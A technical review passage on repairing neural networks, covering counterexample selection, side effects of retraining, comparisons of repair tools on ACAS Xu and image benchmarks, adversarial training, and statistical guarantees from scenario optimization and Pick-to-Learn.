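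For a network, gradients take the place of the inputs. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the satisfaction function at $x$ with respect to the parameters, and $g(z)$ the gradient of whichever score matters at $z$. The smallest change that fixes $x$ moves the score at $z$ by about

$$\frac{v\; g(x) \cdot g(z)}{|g(x)|^2}.$$

Raising one score also raises the other if their gradients agree, and lowers it if they conflict. The formula is accurate only for small changes, because larger ones switch neurons on or off, which changes the gradients. Fixing a large violation therefore has side effects that are larger and harder to predict.

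*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) measured conflict between the gradients of two losses used to train an image classifier. One loss rewarded correct answers, and the other rewarded processing an altered image the same way as the original. The gradients conflicted on over 40% of the parameters. Removing the part of the second loss responsible for most of the conflict raised the average similarity of the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 82.9% to 82.5%. Separate normalisation layers for ordinary and altered images raised accuracy to 84.4% on their own and to 85.5% combined with the first change, so conflicting gradients are evidently only part of the problem.

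### Small violations first?

Choosing counterexamples with small violations and little in common with ordinary inputs only postpones the larger change, because a loop that ends only with a verifier's proof must eventually remove the large violations too, including those closest to ordinary data. The formula seems to favour these milder counterexamples because they change the output at $z$ less. If $v$ were 0.2 instead of 2, for example, that output would change by only 0.1.

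Fixing $x$ later can even make the side effects worse. Suppose a second, milder counterexample, $(0.6, 0.8)$, needs its output to rise by 1. Fixing $x$ first raises that output by 1.2, which is enough, so the total weight change is $(2, 0)$. If retraining starts with the second counterexample, the weights change by $(0.6, 0.8)$. This raises the output at $x$ by only 0.6, so the weights must change by another $(1.4, 0)$. The total change is then $(2, 0.8)$, and the output at $z$ rises by 1.8 instead of 1.

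The extra 0.8 is left over from a fix that later became unnecessary. Retraining removes it if the loss pulls the weights back towards their original values, but not if retraining continues from the current weights until every counterexample passes. Such leftovers might explain the tiny advantage in accuracy that worst violations had on ACAS Xu in the 2023 comparison of verifiers.

### Keeping the original data in training

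An engineer can protect $z$ by adding it to the training data with its original output as the target. The weight change must then raise the output at $x$ by 2 and leave the output at $z$ alone, which gives $(2, -1)$. This change is only slightly longer than $(2, 0)$, but it lowers the output at $(0, 1)$ by 1, which the first fix did not affect. Protecting $(0, 1)$ as well would make the repair impossible, since keeping the outputs at both $z$ and $(0, 1)$ constant would prevent either weight from changing. A network has far more parameters, so an engineer can protect more inputs and still make the repair, but the training data still protect only inputs that the network processes much like the ones in the data.

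SpecRepair protects ordinary behaviour by keeping the original training loss alongside the penalties. When the training data are unavailable, as for ACAS Xu, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues draw inputs uniformly at random and use the original network's outputs as targets, which requires no labels. Samples on which the original network violates the specification should be left out, because they would train the repaired network to keep the violation.

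Uniform samples also give little protection close to the region under repair. ACAS Xu inputs include distances up to 60,760 feet, speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the network's own aircraft, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second for the intruder. Property 2 covers about 8% of the distance range and 5% of each speed range, or roughly 1/5,000 of the input space. A uniform sample of 100,000 inputs would contain about 20 from that region and not many more from just outside it, where the side effects are likely to be strongest. Sampling more densely around the region's edge would improve this and take little extra computation.

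A broad comparison gives some support to retraining the whole network. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods on five image datasets, with separate images for repair, validation and testing. Methods that retrain or adjust the whole model raised accuracy by an average of 0.17% relative to the original model, while methods that edit selected neurons lowered it by 1.01%. These methods differ in much more than their data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of mixing in ordinary examples.

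### SpecRepair and other repair tools

In 2021, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three other tools on 36 ACAS Xu repairs, 33 of them for property 2. They measured accuracy as how often the repaired network gave the same advice as the original on uniformly sampled inputs.

| Tool | Successful repairs | Median accuracy | Median change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 |
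| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996 |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.0 |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | – |

Minimal modification uses an exact solver to look for the smallest sufficient parameter change, and it always ran out of time. The repair method causes this failure regardless of which counterexamples are used.

Much of SpecRepair's lead in accuracy probably comes from its training loss, which rewards reproducing the original network's scores on uniform samples, the same kind of samples used in the test. nRepair's loss has no such term and only favours an acceptable answer, which explains why its scores could move so far from the original network's.

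The median of 87.6% for nRepair is also hard to reconcile with its design. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, divide the property's input set into pieces and make a modified copy of the network for each faulty piece. One counterexample guides each copy's repair, which changes the outputs of about three neurons on average. A gate sends an input to a modified copy only if it lies in the corresponding piece, and the original network handles everything else. For property 2, this system would have to agree with the original on at least 99.98% of uniform samples. The lower median suggests that the comparison applied modified copies to the whole input space, unless the version tested worked differently.

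Dong and colleagues found 97.5% agreement inside the property's input set, on inputs that the original network already handled correctly. They also tried modified copies of image classifiers on all inputs, while warning that the copies are not meant for this. The smallest digit classifier kept 98.7% of its original accuracy, but the largest kept only 65.5%. Confining a repair to the region that needs it can therefore prevent a large loss of accuracy.

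DL2 succeeded on only three networks, so its median is not very informative. SpecRepair kept more of the original advice on two of those networks and far less on the third, $N_{2,7}$, the network it damaged badly. DL2 differs from SpecRepair in its loss, weights and search for counterexamples, and any of these could have contributed to DL2's failures.

The other two benchmarks each had 100 repairs, every one for robustness around a single image. Accuracy here is ordinary test accuracy.

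| Network (original accuracy) | Tool | Successful repairs | Median accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (97.8%) | SpecRepair | 100 | 96.0% | 69.3% |
| MNIST | nRepair | 84 | 97.3% | 59.9% |
| MNIST | DL2 | 10 | 91.9% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (58.6%) | SpecRepair | 88 | 69.6% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | DL2 | 100 | 61.8% | 58.7% |

On MNIST, the choice of counterexamples may explain part of the difference in success rates. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues suspect that DL2's search works poorly on this network, which had already been trained to resist attack. Giving every tool the same counterexamples would show whether the choice matters, but in the comparison each tool finds its own.

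On CIFAR-10, both tools increased the network's accuracy. The original network was apparently undertrained, and repair trained it further. SpecRepair's lead of almost eight points therefore shows mainly that its extra training helped more with the ordinary task, and is weak evidence about the side effects of removing counterexamples.

These results are now five years old. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) repaired all 36 of their safety-property cases, while the best earlier provable method they tested repaired eight. They argue that many provable methods damage ordinary performance because they can edit only the last few layers, and so have to change those layers a lot. Their method corrects the early layers and leaves the final ones unchanged. The improvement again comes from how the repair changes the network, while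 the violations it targets stay the same.

### Training on milder violations

The best evidence for using milder violations comes from adversarial training. The standard method trains on the most damaging alteration its search can find, much as a repair loop might train on the worst violation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, object that the strongest alterations can push an image far into another class's region, making it hard for the network to fit both classes.

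Their alternative, friendly adversarial training, picks the least damaging image among those that the network already misclassifies. Write $\ell(\tilde{x}, y)$ for the loss on an altered image $\tilde{x}$ when the right class is $y$. The method looks for

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\ \ell(\tilde{x}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(\tilde{x}, y) - \min_{c}\ \ell(\tilde{x}, c) \ge \rho,$$

where $c$ ranges over all classes and the margin $\rho$ ensures that the mistake is a clear one. In practice, the usual search simply stops between zero and three steps after the first mistake. If it never finds a mistake, training uses the strongest alteration it reached.

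On CIFAR-10, a large network trained this way had 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images and 46.1% under a 20-step attack. An earlier paper reported 87.3% and 45.8% for standard adversarial training. Letting the search run longer after the first mistake steadily lowered accuracy on ordinary images, while robustness stopped improving after about two extra steps. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy on ordinary images.

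That conclusion was too strong. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out that friendly training still lowered a similar network's ordinary accuracy from around 95% to around 89%, compared with training on unaltered images. In its own tests, a large vision transformer's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 94.2%.

Stronger attacks also revealed a loss of robustness. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines several kinds of attack and needs no tuning. The table gives later results on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its altered version.

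| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.06% | 46.26% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 89.34% | 43.05% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Friendly version of TRADES | 84.52% | 53.51% |
| TRADES with a different weight decay | 85.49% | 53.94% |

The first two rows come from *Rethinking Invariance Regularization*, which copied the friendly result from another paper. Friendly training gained 3.3 points of ordinary accuracy and lost 3.2 points of robustness. The friendly TRADES result, which barely differs from that of ordinary TRADES, is from *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust networks. The network's accuracy suggests that it was trained on a doubled range of alterations. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) did better on both measures by changing only the weight decay, a routine setting that keeps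 parameters small, so choosing milder examples mattered less than adjusting this setting.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still found the trade worthwhile, choosing friendly training for its balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. But a repair loop with a verifier can't make this trade, because a repair is finished only when no violations remain. Adversarial training has no such requirement, and attacks still succeeded on roughly half of the images for every network in the table.

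Mild violations could still be useful early in a repair, when the worst ones make retraining fail. Zhang and colleagues found that standard adversarial training of a mid-sized network failed once alterations could exceed about 6% of the pixel range, while friendly training with the earliest stopping rules still worked. Starting with mild violations would probably take extra rounds, since *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* reports that friendly training gains robustness more slowly.

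### What average accuracy hides

A median or average over many repairs can hide one very bad result. SpecRepair's median on MNIST was 96.0%, but one repair left the network at 69.3%. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) counted the correct decisions that fine-tuning turned into wrong ones in networks with 433 parameters. The median over 90 runs was 32, but the worst run had 2,538.

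For a single repair, overall accuracy can remain high despite damage concentrated in one class or region. With ten equally common classes, a 10-point loss in one class lowers the average by only one point. On ACAS Xu, an accuracy of 99.5% means the advice changed on 0.5% of the input space, which is about 25 times the size of the region that property 2 covers. Those changes could be scattered along the boundaries between advisories, where they may matter little, or form a solid block of bad advice next to the repaired region.

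In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) give an extreme example of concentrated errors. They trained small transformers to count how often each symbol appears in a sequence. One passed every sampled test, but a verifier found an input on which it failed. They then checked a second network of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors, all on inputs where a symbol appeared six or seven times. The network failed on 19% of the 222 such inputs.

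Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. All five then answered every possible input in the domain correctly, which also ruled out side effects there. ACAS Xu has too many possible inputs for such an exhaustive test, but an engineer can at least break accuracy down by advisory and by distance from the repaired region.

Overall accuracy also hides new errors that are offset by corrections. If a repair corrects 12% of all answers and spoils another 12%, accuracy stays the same. For this reason, You and colleagues report the negative flip rate, the share of test inputs that the original network got right and the repaired one gets wrong. On one dataset, a method called Editable Training left accuracy within half a percentage point of the original 65.5% but had a negative flip rate of 12.45%. People who had learned when to trust the original network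 would have to relearn this for the repaired one.

Tests of accuracy and error correction can miss some side effects. The clustering method HUDD was in the best group of the 16 methods for both accuracy and errors corrected, but in the worst group for resistance to adversarial attack. Without a robustness test, HUDD would have looked like one of the safest choices.

Training can target the weakest class directly. *WAT* (2023) does this in adversarial training. It raises robust accuracy on the worst class of CIFAR-10 by at least 0.9 points over the methods it was compared with, but lowers the average somewhat. In formal repair, an engineer can extend the specification with any property the network already satisfies, so that the final proof covers it too. This makes the repair harder. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried to repair one ACAS Xu network for five properties together, SpecRepair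 ran out of time.

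## Whether fixes extend to violations not trained on

A verifier's proof can establish that a repair holds on every input the specification covers, including those not used in training. Ma and colleagues' tool, ProRepair, obtains such a proof by splitting the input set into boxes. It returns the network only when every requirement has a guaranteed lower bound of at least zero on every box.

The proof covers only the specified input set. It does not cover an intruder slightly closer than property 2 specifies, or property 8. It also depends on the property's exact wording. Ma and colleagues require "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score under property 2, which means that the network must advise it. The original property only requires that it not have the highest score. Their version is stronger, so proving it also proves the original. They report no accuracy for these repairs, so the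 networks' behaviour outside the 36 successful proofs is unmeasured.

Often no verifier can handle the network, or engineers know the system only from recorded runs. They then have only samples of the inputs, so the best they can get is a statistical guarantee.

### What 100 random inputs guarantee

Take the one-parameter model again, with output $\theta - x$ and the requirement that the output be non-negative for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Draw 100 values of $x$ uniformly at random and choose the smallest $\theta$ that satisfies the requirement at all of them. This $\theta$ equals the largest sample, and the share of inputs that still violate the requirement is $1 - \theta$. That share exceeds 5% only if all 100 samples fell below 0.95, which has probability

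$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006.$$

So there is a 99.4% chance that at most 5% of inputs still violate the requirement.

Only the largest of the 100 samples affects the repair, so deleting the other 99 would leave $\theta$ unchanged. But the guarantee depends on them, because with a single random sample the chance of leaving more than 5% of inputs in violation is 95%. The repaired model handles those 99 inputs correctly without having needed them in training, which is evidence that it will handle most new inputs too.

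In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a general version. It applies to convex problems with $d$ adjustable parameters and $N$ constraints drawn independently at random. Let $V$ be the probability that the solution violates a new constraint drawn in the same way. Then

$$P(V > \varepsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

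With one parameter, the right-hand side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, as in the example. The proof relies on support constraints, which are constraints whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with $d$ parameters has at most $d$ support constraints, and the bound is exact when there are always exactly $d$.

For ten parameters and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, Campi and Garatti calculate that 581 samples are enough to keep $V$ below 5%, 2,942 to keep it below 1%, and 29,513 to keep it below 0.1%. Retraining a network isn't a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Even if it did, an ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, and the formula would require about 266,000 samples for a 50% chance that $V$ is below 5%.

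The percentages apply to the distribution the samples came from. If that distribution is uniform but the inputs in practice cluster near $x = 1$, the model may fail far more than 5% of the time.

### Counterexamples found by search are not random draws

In the one-parameter model, the least helpful early-exit verifier leaves $\theta$ at about 0.49 after 100 rounds. The model then satisfies all 100 constraints on its list but still violates the requirement on 51% of inputs. If the 100 constraints had come from random draws, the chance of violating the requirement on more than 5% of inputs would have been 0.6%. With an optimal verifier, one counterexample is enough to remove all violations. We therefore can't use the number of counterexamples on the list to infer how many violations remain.

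The proof sketch in *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) relies on constraints being sampled independently. A solution that violates more than a share $\varepsilon$ of constraints satisfies one random constraint with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and $N$ independent ones with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This step fails for counterexamples from a search tool, because the tool picks each input after examining the current network, so the inputs are neither independent of one another nor typical of the input set.

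The easiest remedy is to test the network on 100 new inputs, drawn at random after the last retraining. A network with more than 5% violations would again have at most a 0.6% chance of handling all of them correctly. This works for any network and any way of choosing the counterexamples.

Each time the engineer retrains a failed network and tests it again, there is another chance that a bad network will pass by luck. Over ten tests, the probability that a bad network passes can reach about 6%.

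New inputs are very easy to get for ACAS Xu, because a computer can generate them and they need no labels. Recorded runs of a real machine, or images that people have to label, are harder to get, and reserving some for testing leaves fewer for training.

### Selecting from a random pool

Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a way to use the same data for both purposes. The engineer draws a pool of $N$ inputs at random and then runs a loop that closely resembles repair:

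1. Start with an initial network and an empty training list.
2. Test the network on every pool input that is not on the list. If none of them fails, stop.
3. Add the input with the largest violation to the list.
4. Retrain on the list and return to step 2.

Suppose the loop stops with $k$ inputs on the list. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chance that the final network fails on a new random input is at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the solution of

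$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-k} \frac{\binom{N-j}{k}}{(1-\varepsilon)^{j}} = \frac{N}{\delta}\binom{N}{k}.$$

For a pool of 1,000 inputs and 99% confidence, this gives:

| Inputs used for training | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 7.8% |
| 100 | 13.7% |

The guarantee still holds despite the selection because the unused inputs had so little influence on the result. Running the loop on only the $k$ selected inputs, which statisticians call a compression set, would select them in the same order and return the same network. That network passed on the other $N-k$ inputs without being trained on them, so they test it almost as well as fresh inputs would.

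In the one-parameter model with a pool of 100, the loop picks the largest sample, retrains once and stops. At 99% confidence, the formula then limits the remaining violations to 8.6%, compared with 4.5% from the theorem for convex problems on the same data. The limit is weaker because the result holds for any training method, including gradient descent on a network, with any penalty weights and with the original training data mixed in. Retraining doesn't have to correct every input on the list, and the loop always ends because the pool is finite.

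The engineer need not pick the worst violation either. Paccagnan and colleagues also allow an ordering that depends on the inputs already on the list, which would cover a rule such as "take the failure farthest from those already chosen". A rule that first clusters the whole pool doesn't fit this form directly, because its choices depend on inputs that are never added to the list. A similar guarantee holds if the engineer adds several inputs per round. The engineer may also stop early if the inputs still failing count towards $k$. For example, if the loop stops with 10 inputs on the list and 40 failures left, the limit is the one for $k = 50$.

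The ranking can be approximate. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) uses a statistically calibrated estimate of which point is worst and derives a guarantee for this approximate ranking.

These limits are easy to misread when judging a repair, because they concern how often the final network fails, and the original network may also have failed rarely. If the original network violated a property on 0.5% of inputs, a limit of 0.9% could hold even if the repair fixed nothing. Drawing the pool at random from the original network's violations would give a more useful number. With 1,000 such violations, ten of them used for training, the engineer could be 99% confident that at most 2.5% of the original violations remain, weighted by how often the sampling finds them. The engineer would still need to check separately for new violations.

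### Barrier certificates from recorded runs

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, apply the same idea to a safety proof. They train a network to be a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that shows that a system stays out of unsafe states for a time $T$. It must be zero or less at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. Along each path, it must also rise more slowly than

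$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\min_{\text{unsafe}} B - \max_{\text{start}} B\right),$$

so that it cannot climb from its highest starting value to its lowest unsafe value in the time available. The pool consists of recorded paths from random starting states. The method extends an earlier one for systems that move in discrete steps, which Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, also used for proofs that a system reaches a goal.

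Training begins with the conditions on starting and unsafe states, which need no recorded paths. After that, each step of the algorithm compares the paths in the pool with the worst path on the training list:

1. Find the paths whose loss is at least as high as that of the worst listed path.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each of them and at the worst listed path.
3. If one of these gradients points away from the listed path's gradient, or at right angles to it, add that path to the list and take a training step that lowers its loss.
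4. Otherwise, take a training step that lowers the loss of the worst listed path.

The steps repeat until the highest loss in the pool stops improving. If some paths still fail, an outer loop removes the listed paths from the pool and trains again on the rest. The removed paths still count towards the compression set.

A high loss is therefore not enough to get a path onto the list. Suppose the worst listed path has the gradient $(1, 0)$, and two paths with higher losses have the gradients $(0.8, 0.3)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$. Training on the listed path already reduces the loss on the first of these, so the algorithm leaves it out, even if its loss is the highest in the pool. Training on the listed path would increase the loss on the second, so the algorithm adds it to the list. Selecting for conflict between fixes as well as for high loss should keep the list short.

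The bound is nearly the same as before. With $k$ paths in the compression set, $\varepsilon$ solves

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-k} \frac{\binom{N-j}{k}}{(1-\varepsilon)^{j}} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3N} \binom{N+j}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{j} = \frac{2N}{\delta}\binom{N}{k},$$

where the second sum adds almost nothing in the cases below. The recordings contain only certain moments of each path. Rickard and colleagues therefore require the rate condition to hold with an extra margin, which they calculate from how fast the system and the function can change. This extends the guarantee to the moments in between.

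On a two-dimensional model of a jet engine, the experiment used 1,000 paths and took 367 seconds on average over five runs. It gave an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.49% at 99% confidence, which by the formula corresponds to a compression set of three or four paths. On a four-dimensional system with 100 paths, the limit was 21.5% at 99.999% confidence. This also corresponds to a set of three or four paths, so the much weaker limit comes from the smaller pool and the stricter confidence level. A limit that high would be of little use as a safety guarantee, but recording more paths should lower it.

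Rickard and colleagues compare their method with an older one that samples pairs of successive states. For the jet engine, the older method used 257,149 pairs and took 5,123 seconds, but it guarantees with the same confidence that the system is always safe. For the four-dimensional system, it would need at least $10^{19}$ samples and still give practically no confidence.

This comparison varies the whole method, so it can't show whether selecting by conflicting gradients beats selecting by loss alone. A simple experiment would be to run both rules on the same pool and compare the sizes of their compression sets. The size matters because a rule that needs fewer paths gives a stronger guarantee.

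### How far ProRepair's fixes extend

Most papers on repair tools report a measured score on held-out inputs rather than a bound. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* defines generalization as correct behaviour on inputs similar to the repaired ones, and drawdown as the loss of correct behaviour on other inputs. In one example, a digit classifier's accuracy falls from 96.5% to 20% on foggy images. The method can guarantee the right answer for every amount of fog between a clear image and its foggy version. This guarantee does not cover generalization, which here means reading other foggy digits correctly.

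Ma and colleagues used this kind of test in 2025, with 15 corruptions of handwritten digits, such as fog, blur and stripes. For each corruption, they set aside 9,000 of the 10,000 images to measure generalization and drew 100 at random from the remaining 1,000 for the repair. The table gives averages over the 15 corruptions for one network. PRDNN is the tool from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, APRNN is a later tool that keeps the network's architecture, and REASSURE adds a small patch network for each repaired input.

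| Tool | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on held-out corrupted digits | Net share of held-out errors corrected | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 96.3% | 75.3% | – | – |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 52% | 1.6 |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 20% | 99.8 |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 6% | 5.1 |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 0.5% | 1,921 |

The fourth column is calculated from the third to account for held-out images that the original network already read correctly, which make every tool look better than it is. REASSURE, for example, scored 75.4% but corrected almost nothing beyond the images it was given. The averages also hide large differences between corruptions. ProRepair corrected a net 76% of the held-out errors on foggy digits but only 8% on digits crossed by a dotted line, where the original network was already right 94% of the time.

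All four tools corrected every image used in the repair, but depending on the method, a repair can correct half of the held-out errors or almost none. Success on the training counterexamples is therefore no guide to how far a fix extends.

ProRepair's advantage may come from a safety margin. A network's early layers turn the input into a list of features, and its last layers turn the features into an answer. For each counterexample, ProRepair looks for a small box of features that all lead to the right answer, then trains the early layers to move the counterexample's features towards the centre of the box. A similar image whose features land slightly off centre is still inside the box. When Ma and colleagues moved the features towards a single point instead of a box, generalization was clearly worse. Larger boxes helped up to a moderate size.

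ProRepair was also tested on backdoors, hidden patterns that make a network give an answer chosen by an attacker. It trained on 50 random failures in each of 24 main cases, covering two types of network, four image datasets and three attacks. On held-out images with the same pattern, the repaired networks were right 73% of the time on average, ranging from 29% to 98%. The lowest scores were on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by just under two percentage points on average.

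In all these tests the counterexamples were random failures. Ma and colleagues varied the repair tool and the number of failures, but not the rule for selecting them. Increasing the number from 10 to 100 helped PRDNN and APRNN generalize but mattered less for ProRepair. The car-detector study and the 2026 comparison of image-altering rules did vary the selection rule and scored held-out failures, but each used only one way of retraining. An experiment that tested several selection rules with each of several repair tools, on the same 1,000 images, would show whether a good rule can improve generalization in a tool that otherwise generalizes poorly.

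One of Ma and colleagues' experiments comes close to varying how counterexamples are selected. For ACAS Xu, ProRepair searches each box for an approximately worst input and splits boxes that fail verification, so where it splits affects which counterexamples it finds. Splitting along the input with the greatest estimated effect on the violated requirements, taking the box's width into account, repaired all 36 networks in 4.4 seconds on average. Splitting along the widest side repaired 34, in 7.5 seconds on average. The experiment did not measure generalization.

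### Transformers trained on their own failures

In *Teaching by Failure*, Vejendla (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on problems they had got wrong. The tasks included adding whole numbers, sorting lists and checking whether brackets match. In each of five rounds, a program generated 50,000 problems, ordinary code checked the network's answers, and the network trained on its earlier data plus the failures. For addition, the initial training data used numbers of at most three digits. The main score is the area under the curve of accuracy against problem length, for problems longer than those in the initial data.

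| Training data or method | Addition | Sorting | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Plus random new problems | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lengths increased in fixed stages | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Low-loss problems first | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Initial data only, architecture designed for long inputs | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Plus the network's own failures | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

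Accuracy on short problems did not fall. The network scored higher when trained on failures than on any of the other kinds of data, but the experiment didn't compare ways of selecting among failures. The network trained on every failure found, except those nearly identical to an example already in the training set. That filter is a kind of selection rule, but Vejendla didn't run the loop without it.

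Some of the gain may also not be generalization to new lengths. The program proposed longer numbers in later rounds, up to 11 digits in the fifth, so the training data probably included some of the supposedly unseen lengths by then. The paper doesn't say whether the random problems were equally long. If they were shorter, length alone could explain much of the gap.

The scores also depend on training time. On sorting, training on random problems scores only 0.16 in the main results table, but it reached 0.25 after 16.5 hours. Training on failures reached 0.25 in 5.6 hours. The network evidently learned faster from failures, but the table probably overstates their long-run advantage.

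Vejendla also tested the network trained on addition on subtraction, a task outside its specification, without further training. It solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 0.1% for the network trained only on the initial data. In the 2026 study of selection rules, retraining on one cluster of failures helped other clusters far more than this, but those clusters belonged to the same task.
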